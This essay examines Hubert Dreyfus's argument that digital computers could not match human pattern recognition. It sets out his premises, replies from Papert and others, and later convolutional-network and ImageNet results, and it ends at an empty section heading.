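# Dreyfus's claim that computers could not match human pattern recognition

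## What pattern recognition programs did in the 1960s, and what Dreyfus predicted

Pattern recognition means identifying something (a letter, a face, a spoken word) from sensory input that varies from one occasion to the next. People do it constantly and with little effort. A handwritten A can be tall, squat, tilted or missing half its crossbar, and a reader still recognizes it. Computer scientists began trying to give machines this ability in the 1950s, and by the mid-1960s progress was slow enough for a critic to ask whether they could succeed at all.

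Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT and, from 1968, at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that people recognise patterns in ways that no list of traits can capture. He believed digital computers could use only such lists, and he concluded that they would not match people at recognising patterns.

Dreyfus first set out the argument in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, a California research institute where he had given an informal talk on the subject the year before. He expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which contains his most explicit forecast about pattern recognition. A second edition followed in 1979 and a third, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, in 1992.

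### Templates and trait lists

Reading machines already existed when Dreyfus began to write, but they could read only limited kinds of print. Bledsoe and Browning (1959), in *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine*, noted that some needed a special typeface, others could read only one typeface, and others needed magnetic ink.

The simplest method was template matching, in which the program stored one standard picture of each letter. It first normalised each new letter by scaling it to a standard size, turning it upright and cleaning up stray marks and gaps. It then laid the result over each stored picture and named the letter whose picture fitted best. This worked well when the letters all came from the same typewriter, but badly on handwriting, because one person's A may overlap less with another person's A than with somebody's R.

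A more flexible method was to check the figure for individual properties, such as whether it enclosed a space, how many loose ends it had, and whether it had a horizontal stroke near the middle. Each of these properties is a trait, which engineers call a feature. The programmer looked for traits that stayed the same despite changes in size and slant, and the program compared the traits it found with a definition of each letter.

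Programs commonly used the answers in one of two ways. In a decision tree, the program asks one question at a time and each answer determines the next question, so one wrong answer can send it down the wrong branch permanently. Pandemonium, a program by the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, instead combined the probabilities that each trait in a set was present. A smudge that hid one trait did less harm because the other traits could outweigh it.

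Dreyfus called the trait approach surprisingly successful where a few specific traits were enough. A program from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory transcribed hand-sent Morse code, and other programs read print in several typefaces and a limited set of handwritten words. But he objected that each program was engineered separately and did not carry over to the next problem, and he could quote people who built such systems in support. Murray Eden, a pattern recognition researcher, wrote in 1968 that the successful methods relied on rules made for one set of patterns and would probably be of little use for any other. In the same year, Laveen Kanal and B. Chandrasekaran reported that machines could handle print in many typefaces, but that every attempt at joined-up handwriting had failed. They saw a similar gap between recognising single spoken words and following continuous speech.

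The field's own deadlines had also slipped. Dreyfus recalled a 1957 claim that a machine able to read a whole page at a glance was about two years away. In 1959 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, by then a sceptic about machine translation, estimated that a reliable and versatile print reader was five years away. In 1963 Anthony Oettinger, who had built one of the first mechanical dictionaries, expected machines to read only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript, for the foreseeable future. Dreyfus's survey of the state of the field was therefore close to what the engineers were telling each other.

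### A program that made its own traits

People supplied every trait used in these programs. Selfridge and the psychologist Ulric Neisser presented this as a challenge in *Pattern Recognition by Machine* (1960), an article for Scientific American. "No current program can generate test features of its own," they wrote, in a passage Dreyfus quoted in both the paper and the book. Until that changed, the ingenuity of programmers would limit what a program could recognise, and Selfridge and Neisser could barely guess how to change it.

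Uhr and Vossler's *A Pattern-Recognition Program That Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts Its Own Operators* described a program that started with no traits. It received each pattern as a 20-by-20 grid of filled and empty cells. To make a trait, it copied a 5-by-5 patch from a random place in the pattern. It then marked some cells in the patch to be ignored, so that the patch would still match if a stroke varied slightly. These were the empty cells next to filled ones and a random share of the rest.

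The program slid each patch over the whole figure and recorded how often it matched, where the matches lay on average, and how far they were from the centre. It compared these numbers with a stored list for every pattern it had processed before, multiplied each difference by a weight, and chose the pattern with the smallest weighted difference. It learned by adjusting the weights. It raised a number's weight if using that number alone would have led it to choose the right pattern over a close rival, and lowered the weight if it would have chosen the rival. It also replaced patches that did poorly for long enough with new ones.

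Dreyfus mentioned this program as a possible exception, but mistakenly set it aside because he said it recognised only five letters and so had not been tested enough. Some early runs did use only the letters A to E. In those runs, the program used traits that the programmers had supplied and got roughly 70 to 80 per cent right. But Uhr and Vossler also reported on a faster version that learned all 26 hand-printed capitals and then correctly named 96 per cent of letters in samples it had not trained on. It recognised the spoken numbers from zero to four without error, including in new recordings. It also did better than any of the people they tested on sets of meaningless shapes, which they chose so that human subjects could not draw on a lifetime of reading. These results are in the chapter of the 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought* that Dreyfus cited in his notes.

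One of the tests bears directly on what Dreyfus later predicted. Uhr and Vossler used ten patterns, a mix of cartoon faces from newspaper strips and simple objects, such as shoes and pliers, from mail-order catalogues. The program got 95 per cent right on drawings it had trained on and 70 per cent on new ones. The result is limited, because the new drawings amounted to a single set on a very coarse grid, and telling five cartoon characters apart is much easier than recognizing a friend in a crowd. On new samples of separated Arabic letters, the program got only 55 per cent right. Still, this was a modest answer to the challenge of 1960, well before Dreyfus's book came out.

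### The forecast

Dreyfus accepted that the Uhr-Vossler program showed the problem of generating traits to be "partially soluble", but he did not think this mattered much. In the 1965 paper he said only that mechanical recognition, including this program, was still rigid enumeration without the flexibility of human perception. In 1972 he went further, writing that as long as recognition depends on a limited set of features, "whether ad hoc ...", it has gone about as far as it can go. His forecast therefore covered traits that a program found for itself as well as those that programmers wrote by hand.

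Dreyfus's reason in that passage was speed. A machine can look up only so many traits in a reasonable time, and he believed that existing programs had already reached the limit. That is weak support for a claim with no end date, because the limit was rising as he wrote. The first version of the Uhr-Vossler program took about 25 seconds per character on an IBM 709 when choosing among five patterns. By simplifying the program, Uhr and Vossler made it about 40 times faster, and a newer IBM machine made it at least five times faster again. Dreyfus had other reasons, to do with how people see, and the forecast depends on those.

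The forecast takes its most general form in a table near the end of the book, where Dreyfus sorts intelligent activity into four areas. Each area has its own sort of game, problem, translation task and pattern, and a last row gives the kind of program that suits it. The entries for pattern recognition are these:

| Area | What there is to recognise | Kind of program |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic (fixed responses) | Rigid patterns | Decision tree, list search, template |
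| Simple formal (explicit rules, easy to compute) | Simple rigid patterns, such as a typed page | Algorithm |
| Complex formal (explicit rules, too many cases to work through) | Complex patterns in noise | Rules of thumb that cut down the search |
| Nonformal (regular, but without explicit rules) | Varied and distorted patterns | None |

Dreyfus's "None" is a prediction as well as a report that nobody had written such a program by 1972. He introduces the table as a way to predict what further progress to expect, and he calls the fourth area "totally intractable" for digital computers. He worries that numbering the areas from one to four is too encouraging, because it suggests that the fourth is only the next step up in difficulty, when he thinks it is different in kind. The 1965 version of the table orders the areas differently, but its entry for varied and distorted patterns is already "None".

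He also gave examples, which make the forecast easier to test. He wrote that patterns as complex as artistic styles and the human face "seem" to require a combination of human abilities "beyond the reach of digital machines". He was nearly as firm about speech, writing that nobody knew how to begin building a versatile machine that typed what it heard, and that further progress was unlikely.

### What he left open

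Dreyfus hedged the forecast in several places, and the hedges do not all point the same way.

The first concerns technique. Near the end of the book, Dreyfus concludes that the human way of being in a situation, on which he thinks pattern recognition depends, is "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques". The phrase is awkward because new techniques should not help with something impossible in principle, yet "presently conceivable" suggests that they might, which would make the impossibility only a fact about 1972. He never says which part of the phrase he would give up.

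Dreyfus had no objection to artificial perceivers as such, and saw no reason why one could not build an artificial agent with a body from parts sufficiently like those of a human being. His long-run hope was for "nondigital automata". He put the idea more starkly in his 1965 paper, where he says that significant progress must wait for computers of an entirely different sort, and that the only existing prototype is the human brain.

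Dreyfus says that his target is the attempt to program a computer with ready-made adult intelligence. He asks whether a "child computer" might instead begin with simple fixed responses and acquire intelligence by learning, and replies that the question is beyond the psychology and computing of the day. He plainly doubts that it could, though he offers this only as a doubt. He suspects that learning calls on the same human abilities as mature intelligence does, and he sees no reason to suppose that a machine without human needs and a human body could enter the human world.

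Machines of roughly this kind already existed. Frank Rosenblatt, a researcher at Cornell, worked on perceptrons, networks of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that adjust the strength of their connections as they go through examples. Dreyfus dismisses this line of work in a sentence, saying that its followers have "produced no interesting results" and that he will not deal with them. In a note he cites a newspaper report from June 1963, in which Rosenblatt announced a machine that would listen to any conversation and type it out, and expected to have it running by the autumn.

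Dreyfus based his technical judgment on *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, who found that such networks did well on very simple problems and got rapidly worse on harder ones. The agreement was unusual, because Minsky was one of the main targets of Dreyfus's book, and Papert (1968) had answered the RAND paper in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". The evidence at the time gave both sides good grounds. Uhr and Vossler had also found that networks with random connections identified patterns rather poorly. Yet Dreyfus, who had barely examined the approach, writes three pages later in his notes that the theoretical possibility of learning by a sufficiently complex neural net "is not excluded".

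Dreyfus's forecast can fairly be read in two ways. On the strict reading, it covers all digital computers, whatever program they run. One digital computer that recognises varied and distorted patterns, including faces, as well as people do would refute it, whether a programmer or a training process produced the program. A successful neural network on ordinary chips would count, despite the hope for nondigital machines, since Dreyfus grants in his introduction that a digital computer can simulate an analogue one if a precise mathematical function relates its output to its input.

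On the lenient reading, Dreyfus's prediction covered only the techniques in view in 1972. It did not cover a computer that learned as a child does, or a network far more complex than Rosenblatt's. To refute the prediction on this reading, a machine would have to match human performance while still relying on a limited set of traits, though it could have generated those traits itself.

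## Dreyfus's argument, premise by premise

Dreyfus never set out the argument behind his forecast in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. A computer must recognise every pattern by a list of specific traits.
2. For complex patterns, such lists grow until they are unmanageable.
3. People do not use such lists.
4. Nobody can make explicit what people use instead.
5. Digital computers therefore cannot equal people at recognising patterns.

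Most of the detail in Dreyfus's argument is about four abilities that he thinks people have and computers lack. He drew three from research on chess, translation and problem solving, then combined them into a fourth to explain how we recognise a face or a painter's style.

### Four human abilities

Fringe consciousness is a marginal awareness of cues that shape what we see, though we do not attend to them one by one. Dreyfus illustrates it with a chess player who, thinking aloud, says, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook," and only then starts to work through possible moves. Dreyfus thinks that finding the rook by checking every piece and its defenders would have used up too many of the hundred or so positions a player considers before a move. He concludes that cues from all over the board made that area look worth examining. For contrast, he cites MacHack, a chess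 program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which once considered 26,000 alternatives for a single move. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the machine's figure covers everything it computed, while the human figure presumably covers only what players were aware of considering.

Ambiguity tolerance means narrowing a meaning only as far as the situation requires. "Stay near me" can mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and "keep within a mile" when one astronaut says it to another on the Moon. Both listeners understand this without working out an exact distance. Dreyfus argued that a computer would have to replace the phrase with a precise description before it could act.

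Insight is the ability to tell the essential from the inessential in a given case. Dreyfus took the word from the Gestalt psychologist Max Wertheimer, who used it for grasping the underlying structure of a problem. In pattern recognition, insight affects how people treat noise, meaning stray marks and other interference. A template program had to straighten a crooked letter before identifying it, but a person sees that the letter is crooked and that it is an A at the same time. Dreyfus infers that people ignore noise as inessential rather than testing for it and removing it.

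Perspicuous grouping combines fringe consciousness, insight and a sense of context. Dreyfus built the idea on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about family resemblance. Relatives may resemble each other in build, eye colour or gait even if no single trait is common to them all. Dreyfus thinks that even two relatives need not have an identical trait, because their noses may be similar without being the same. We recognise a new member of the family by comparing it with a paradigm case, or typical example. The 1965 paper applies this to painting. We recognise an unfamiliar Cézanne by thinking of a typical one and, if the picture is unusual, of others that lie between the two.

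### A film and a triangle

Dreyfus supports this account with two cases from outside computing. One is a story about the Soviet film director Vsevolod Pudovkin, taken from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Pudovkin filmed a close-up of the actor Mosjoukin with a completely blank expression. He showed it after a bowl of soup, then after a young woman dead in her coffin, and then after a child playing with a teddy bear. The audience saw a thoughtful man, a grieving man and a smiling man, and admired the actor's range, though the shot was the same each time. Dreyfus points out that no trait of the face could explain the difference.

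That is right about the face, but the viewers had also seen the soup and the coffin, and a program that received the whole sequence would have them as data too. The story therefore counts against programs that look only at the object they have to identify, but not against programs that also use traits of the surroundings.

In the other case, Gelb and Goldstein studied patients with brain injuries, some of whom could no longer recognise a shape at sight. When shown a triangle, they counted its sides and reasoned, "A triangle has three sides. Therefore, this is a triangle." Dreyfus compares them to a digital computer working through a checklist, and adds that they could not manage in everyday life. The case is good evidence that healthy people do not consciously count sides, but it does not show what a healthy brain does instead. The patients were also slow because conscious reasoning is slow,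 and a machine that checks traits need not be.

### The four conditions

Dreyfus sums up by listing four increasingly difficult conditions under which people still recognise patterns. He then says what any system must be able to do to match human performance.

| People recognise a pattern even when | An equal must therefore be able to |
|---|---|
| It is skewed, incomplete, deformed or surrounded by noise | Tell the essential from the inessential features of that instance |
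| The traits are so fine and numerous that searching a branching list of them would become unmanageable | Use cues that remain on the fringes of consciousness |
| The traits depend on context, inside the pattern or around it | Take account of the context |
| There may be no common trait, only overlapping similarities that can take in new variations | See the individual as typical, by relating it to a paradigm case |

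The left-hand column describes performance, which anyone can test, but the right-hand column partly describes how people achieve it, which makes the conditions harder to apply. For example, a machine without consciousness could not use cues on the fringes of consciousness, however many faces it recognised.

The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books in 1973, argued that some of the abilities Dreyfus lists merely restate the task. Solving a complex problem already involves telling the essential from the inessential, so claiming that machines cannot do this amounts to claiming that they cannot solve the problem, without explaining why. Other abilities are kinds of experience, such as the feeling that a situation has suddenly organised itself. A machine may well lack such experiences, but Dreyfus had not shown that it needs them. The fair way to use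 the four conditions is therefore to ask whether a machine can recognise patterns in the circumstances Dreyfus describes, whatever goes on inside it.

### Premise 1: a computer must use a list of traits

Whether this premise is true depends on what counts as a trait. If any number a program computes from its input counts, the premise is true of every program and rules nothing out. If a trait must have a definite meaning by itself, as "encloses a space" does, the premise was already doubtful in the 1960s.

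In his 1968 memo answering Dreyfus's RAND paper and a 1967 article by Dreyfus in the Review of Metaphysics, Papert described a program by A. Guzman that divided a drawing of a scene into separate three-dimensional objects. The program looked for places where one edge ran into another to form a T. A single T did not settle which of the regions around it belonged to an object and which to the background, so the program combined many such ambiguous clues into an interpretation of the whole.

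Papert also imagined a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks. An observer without a copy of the program tries to state its rule. He soon finds descriptions that are roughly right, but may never find the exact one. Even the program would not give him a rule about edges and corners, because its instructions are more like a description of nerve cells firing. Papert concluded that in one important sense nobody can formalise the computer's criteria either. This is a problem for Dreyfus, who treats the lack of a statable rule as a mark of human recognition.

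Premise 1 conflicts with a concession Dreyfus had made in 1965. He accepted that if the brain obeys the laws of physics, a digital computer with enough memory and time could in principle simulate it. Such a computer would recognise faces without being given a list of facial traits. Dreyfus replied that it would be processing information about the brain's chemistry rather than about faces, that nobody knew the equations, and that solving them would take far too long. The point about chemistry matters to a psychologist who wants a program to explain thought, but not to an engineer who only wants it to recognise faces. The other two objections are practical obstacles. Premise 1 may therefore have been true of the programs people could write at the time, but it is not true of digital computers in general.

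### Premise 2: the lists grow unmanageably

A program needs many traits to tell a complicated pattern from many similar ones, and Dreyfus warns that the search grows exponentially as traits are added. The arithmetic is correct, because each yes-or-no trait doubles the number of possible combinations. Thirty traits allow 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. At a million combinations per second, a machine would need about 18 minutes to check them all for one pattern.

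But a program does not have to go through them all. In a balanced decision tree, each question removes half of the remaining combinations, so one question leaves about 537 million and 30 leave exactly one. The program also needs to store only the patterns it knows, not all billion combinations. To tell 1,000 faces apart, a balanced tree needs about ten questions. Dreyfus wrote that a search through a branching list would soon become unmanageable as new patterns were added, but doubling the number of faces adds just one question.

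This is the ideal case, in which the traits divide the faces evenly and every answer is right. If each answer is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the program will get all 30 right only about 74 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per answer, that falls to about 21 per cent. A program that weighs all the traits together, as Pandemonium did, can still recognize a pattern despite a wrong answer, and its work grows only in proportion to the number of patterns. Comparing 30 traits takes 30,000 comparisons for 1,000 faces and 60,000 for 2,000.

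The main difficulty was finding traits that were reliable and distinct enough, and Dreyfus had better evidence for this than for an explosion in search time. In his chapter on the body, he quotes Anthony Oettinger's account of speech-recognition machines, which measured several features of a sound and treated the results as coordinates, so that each word occupied its own block of an imaginary space. The method worked for somewhere between 20 and 100 sounds. Beyond that, the blocks became so small and crowded that the machine could no longer separate them reliably, and a faster search would not have helped.

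Papert objected that Dreyfus wrote as if checking items one by one were the only way to search a long list. He also complained that Dreyfus never considered the size of computers and recognised "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Perhaps a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. This reply would be weak if the work doubled with every trait, since a machine a thousand times as powerful could handle only about ten more traits, but it is strong if the work grows in proportion to the number of patterns. Papert admitted that almost nothing was known about how quickly a computer could find the nearest match in a large list. Premise 2 therefore fails as a general law, though the programs of the day did run into trouble as the number of patterns grew.

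### Premise 3: people do not use such lists

Dreyfus's evidence for this premise comes largely from what recognition is like for the person doing it. Papert replied that our impression of how our minds work does not tell us how a machine must work to get the same result. He thought this impression told us little even about the brain, since he saw no sign of the separate light-sensitive cells in his retina when he looked at a clear blue sky.

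John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar point about likeness in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986). Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had written that people seem to recognise two patterns as similar directly, without first listing their features. McCarthy replied that we can observe our own brain processes only very partially, so our failure to notice smaller steps does not prove that there are none. He allowed that AI might need other kinds of computation besides logical inference.

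Dreyfus had anticipated this kind of objection. If the chess player found the rook by unconsciously running through thousands of possibilities, Dreyfus asks, why did he switch to slow, conscious counting instead of continuing unconsciously until the best move came to him? The switch suggests that noticing the rook and calculating the moves are different processes. But the unconscious process might still be a computation, one that is good at picking out promising areas and bad at following long sequences of moves. Dreyfus says that his argument is not a proof, and claims only that it shifts the burden of proof to the other side.

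There was also a little evidence that people rely on traits more than they realise. Papert knew of studies in which untrained people relied heavily on certain features to recognise faces, and seemed to get better at it when trained to look at specific features. He said he knew too little about the subject to draw conclusions from these findings. Premise 3 is convincing as a description of conscious experience, but whether it also describes what the brain does was an open question that introspection could not settle.

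### Premise 4: nobody can make explicit what people use

Dreyfus's boldest argument for this premise is about context. The look of a person's eyes depends on the whole face, and the look of the face depends on the eyes. Words in a sentence depend on each other in the same way. In 1965, Dreyfus concluded that this makes the task circular for a computer, because "every word must be made determinate before any word can be made determinate".

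Papert answered with school algebra. In the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, we cannot find x without knowing y, or y without knowing x, yet nobody thinks the problem is insoluble. Adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Dreyfus had found a similar circularity in chess, where a full definition of "danger" would have to mention whether other pieces are in danger. Papert replied that programmers define things in terms of themselves all the time. The factorial of a number n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the definition works because it also states that the factorial of 0 is 1.

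In an equation, x and y are fixed symbols before anyone solves it. Dreyfus says the parts of a rhythm lack this independence, because a beat is syncopated only in relation to other beats. Similarly, a hazy film on an apple looks like dust if we take the apple for wax, and like moisture if we take it for fresh fruit. Dreyfus thinks a computer could at best test a series of hypotheses against fixed data, while people do something more flexible.

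The apple example does not establish that much. The same light reaches the eye in both cases, and only the interpretation changes. A program could leave "dust or moisture" undecided until it had identified the kind of apple. Dreyfus's own account of perception going wrong also sounds much like hypothesis testing. He writes that someone who expects water and sips milk is briefly lost and has to "try a new total hypothesis" before the taste makes sense.

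Dreyfus also argued from context that there is no end to the facts that might matter. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. A person would sometimes miss it too, and Papert called this way of arguing the "superhuman human fallacy" because it compares the machine with someone who never overlooks anything.

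Dreyfus's remaining premise concerns family resemblance. In the 1967 article, he wrote that two members of a family need have no "exactly similar" traits in common, and that no list of traits could therefore match human recognition. Papert asked what "exactly similar" meant. Suppose two brothers both have their father's big nose. If their noses must match exactly, they have no such trait in common, but neither do two views of the same man. Not even the crudest program works by exact matches of that kind, so the claim would describe no actual program. If a rough match is enough, a program can record that both noses are larger than average, and the claim would not rule out any program.

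Dreyfus had also said that people use intermediate cases to link an odd member of a family to a typical one. Papert saw no reason why a program could not do this too. A program by T. Evans already found the changes that turned one geometric figure into another, and Papert suggested extending the idea to faces. Dreyfus might object that the program would have a fixed stock of changes, such as enlarging the nose, while people can compare faces in any way they like. Papert doubted that people are so free, and denied that freedom would make them better at the task. MacHack had beaten Dreyfus at chess, even though he was free to do many things that the program could not.

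Dreyfus replied that, whatever list of traits a programmer writes, one can invent a new family member who fits none of them exactly but whom people would still recognise. This works against a list that demands exact matches, but not against a program that stores typical examples and measures how far a new case is from each of them. Dreyfus knew of one attempt to replace all-or-nothing membership with degrees, the "fuzzy sets" of the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, but objected that Zadeh still defined his classes by specific traits.

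Dreyfus's example of the ballpoint pen is harder to answer. A pen was supposed to have a point, but when a writing instrument with a ball at the end appeared, people still called it a pen, presumably because they cared about having a mark that could not be rubbed out. Which traits count can change with our purposes, and a program with a fixed measure of likeness would not adjust to the change. This is a serious objection to fixed lists of traits, but it does not show that a program could never revise its measure.

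### From the premises to the conclusion

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires the assumption that only the human way of recognising patterns can produce human results. Dreyfus did not claim to have shown this by comparing people with machines. In 1965, he wrote that nothing he had said so far ruled out computers processing the same information "in their own way", and that he could set no limit to how closely clever programming might approximate human results. He based the limit instead on his arguments that context is endless and circular, which are the arguments Papert answered most effectively.

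Dreyfus's later appeal to the body does not fill the gap in his argument either. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly until the body takes over, and Dreyfus argues that the rules a scientist would use to describe the finished skill need not play any part in producing it. He may be right, but an engineer needs only the description. Williams observed in The New York Review of Books that differential equations describe the movements of planets, which do not solve any equations. Williams found no good argument in the book that intelligent behaviour could not be described in this way.

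By itself, Dreyfus's argument shows only that people usually recognise things without consciously going through a list, and that programs will fail on difficult patterns if their traits are defined without regard to context. Neither point limits what digital computers can do. But Papert had no program that could do what Dreyfus said was impossible. He admitted that programs which compared faces by simple measurements, such as the length of the nose, were not yet good enough to identify a wanted criminal. He expected better results from a new program by Bledsoe, co-author of the 1959 paper on reading machines, that would account for a face's three-dimensional shape, but he would not predict how well it would work.

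## Convolutional networks, ImageNet and the premise about trait lists

Forty years after *What Computers Can't Do*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto had the kind of program that Papert had lacked. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) described a program that sorted ordinary photographs into 1,000 categories, including cowboy boots and more than a hundred breeds of dog. It was a convolutional network, a layered program that learns from examples which small image filters to apply and how to combine them. It ran on two graphics cards, which are ordinary digital hardware.

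### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a black-and-white photograph as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers, called weights. The program lays the filter over a patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel's number by the weight on top of it, and adds up the results.

A 3×3 filter whose columns hold −1, 0 and +1 responds to vertical edges. On a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right, with columns of 0, 0 and 1, each row gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the three rows total 3. On a patch of uniform brightness, the left column cancels the right and the total is 0. A fainter edge, with 0.5 in place of 1, gives 1.5, so the response varies with the edge's contrast.

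The program slides the filter over the whole picture and records the total at each position, which produces a map of where the vertical edges are. The Toronto network then changed every negative total to zero. An edge that goes from bright to dark would score −3 with this filter, so it would become zero on the map, and detecting it requires a separate filter.

The first layer of the Toronto network had 96 filters, each 11 pixels square. Filters in the second layer slide over the maps from the first, so they can respond to combinations, such as a vertical edge meeting a horizontal one. Filters in each later layer draw on a larger area of the picture. A 3×3 filter on top of another 3×3 filter covers 5×5 pixels, and a third covers 7×7. After some layers, the program keeps only the largest total in each small neighbourhood, which makes the exact position of an edge matter less.

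By the end, the layers have turned the picture into a row of numbers called features. For each category, the program multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results. The categories with the highest sums are its best guesses. With 2,048 features and 1,000 categories, a common size in later networks, this takes about 2 million multiplications. The Toronto network had 4,096 features at this stage and needed about 4 million.

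Dreyfus expected the search to become unmanageable at this point, but the program does no searching, and doubling the number of categories only doubles the computation in the last step.

The network learns its weights from labelled photographs, and no programmer writes them. The weights start as small random numbers, so the first guesses are no better than chance. For each photograph, the training procedure compares the network's guess with the correct label. It then uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to calculate how much a small change in each weight would reduce it. If a feature is strong in a picture of a leopard and the score for "leopard" is too low, the weight between them goes up. The filters in the earlier layers change in the same way. Training the Toronto network took five to six days, with its 60 million weights adjusted after every 128 pictures.

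By 1963, Uhr and Vossler's program was already sliding small patches over a figure and learning how much weight to give them. But it could only keep or replace a patch, while a convolutional network can adjust every number inside a filter and stacks its filters in layers, each building on the one before. When Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton removed any one of their network's five convolutional layers, its results got worse.

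### The ImageNet record

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs from the web, which people labelled through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. From 2010, a yearly contest called the ImageNet challenge gave teams about 1.2 million of these pictures for training and then tested their programs on others. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. The lowest rates fell quickly:

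| Year | Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Residual network (Microsoft) | 3.57% |

Toronto's winning entry in 2012 had an error of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for its nearest rival. The gap slightly overstates the network's advantage, because the winning entry had trained on extra ImageNet pictures. Without them, its error was 16.4 per cent, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014), an account of the contest's first five years. By 2013, the vast majority of entries used convolutional networks.

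He, Zhang and colleagues won the 2015 ImageNet competition with the method described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Networks with many layers had been hard to train, so they had each group of layers learn a correction to its input instead of a new output. This let them build networks up to 152 layers deep, and their winning entry combined several of these networks.

The winner, GoogLeNet, made more errors than one human annotator and fewer than another. Russakovsky and colleagues tested two people, who saw the list of 1,000 categories with 13 example pictures for each and could choose five categories per picture. The first practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500, with an error rate of 5.1 per cent, compared with GoogLeNet's 6.8 per cent on the same pictures. The second practised on only 100 pictures and then labelled 258, with an error rate of 12.0 per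 cent, compared with GoogLeNet's 5.8 per cent on that sample.

The "human" figure of 5.1 per cent is therefore the score of one well-practised person. Because it is based on a sample of 1,500 pictures, that person's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4.0 to 6.2 per cent. The network's 3.57 per cent is below that range, so it is a real improvement on that person's score, but the comparison doesn't show how a dog breeder or a birdwatcher would have done on the relevant pictures. About 37 per cent of the first annotator's mistakes involved telling apart similar categories, such as breeds of dog, and another 24 per cent came from not realising that the right category was on the list. These are mostly gaps in knowledge and have little to do with the everyday ability that impressed Dreyfus. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's mistakes involved small or thin objects, which caused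 none of the annotator's mistakes.

The labels are another reason not to make much of a percentage point or two. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that only 0.3 per cent were wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked the contest's 50,000 validation pictures and found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the pictures fitted more than one label. Such pictures affect top-5 error less than they would affect the error for a single guess, but with labels this unreliable, the contest cannot show whether people or machines are better when their scores are close.

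Even so, the ImageNet results overturned one entry in Dreyfus's 1972 table, the "None" beside varied and distorted patterns. By 2012 a program could recognize such patterns in photographs that nobody had straightened or cleaned up, though it made many mistakes.

### Is a convolutional network a trait-list program?

In one sense, a convolutional network plainly does use a trait list. Its features are numbers that a digital machine computes by rule, and its last step adds up the evidence from each feature, much as Pandemonium did.

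Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, took this nearly to its limit. They wanted a network whose decisions were easy to explain, so they built BagNet by altering a 50-layer residual network to process only one small patch at a time. BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch, turns them into evidence for each category, and averages the evidence over the picture. The arrangement of the patches doesn't affect the result, so five loose wheels would provide more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would.

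BagNet had the right label among its five best guesses 87.6 per cent of the time with patches 33 pixels square (about 2 per cent of the picture), and 80.5 per cent of the time with patches 17 pixels square (about 0.6 per cent). Brendel and Bethge put the second result level with the Toronto network, though that network's contest entries had scored a few points higher.

BagNet is a problem for Dreyfus's forecast, which covered generated features as well as handwritten ones. The network uses a limited set of generated features and ignores nearly all the context he considered essential, yet its error of 12.4 per cent is less than half that of the best contest entry of 2010.

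It is also more than three times the error of the 2015 winner, and part of that gap probably comes from context. Brendel and Bethge tested this by covering parts of a picture, first separately and then together. If a network treats the parts independently, the effect of covering them together should equal the sum of the separate effects. That was nearly true of VGG-16, an Oxford network, for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. It was less true of deeper and more accurate networks, which do more to combine distant parts.

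There is also a good case that a convolutional network is nothing like the trait lists of the 1960s. A programmer could define a trait such as "encloses a space", and a figure either had it or didn't. A network learns thousands of features, which can be present to different degrees, and most of them have no name.

Dreyfus made this case himself, about much smaller networks. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart granted that, "in one very limited sense", one can describe any successfully trained network in terms of features. Each unit in the first layer above the input responds to a certain set of input patterns. We can invent a name for that set and call the unit a detector of that feature. Units in the next layer detect sets of those features, and so on. The brothers called these "highly abstract features".

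They did not think such features revealed the structure of the subject. If the network learned one more example that it had previously got wrong, at least some of its units would need a new interpretation. In the 1992 introduction to his book, written partly with Stuart, Dreyfus added the example of NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud. It received seven characters at a time and pronounced the middle one. After training, its speech was easy to understand, but when researchers trained it from different random starting weights, they found no higher-order features that were consistent across runs. He concluded that a network can cope with a task without forming a theory of it.

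That may well be right, but his original argument still fails, because it needs both premises and one of them is false however he defines a trait. If a convolutional network counts as a trait-list program, then trait lists can handle varied patterns without an unmanageable search, and his second premise is false. If it does not, then a digital computer can recognise patterns without a trait list, and his first premise is false.

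### What Dreyfus thought a network would need

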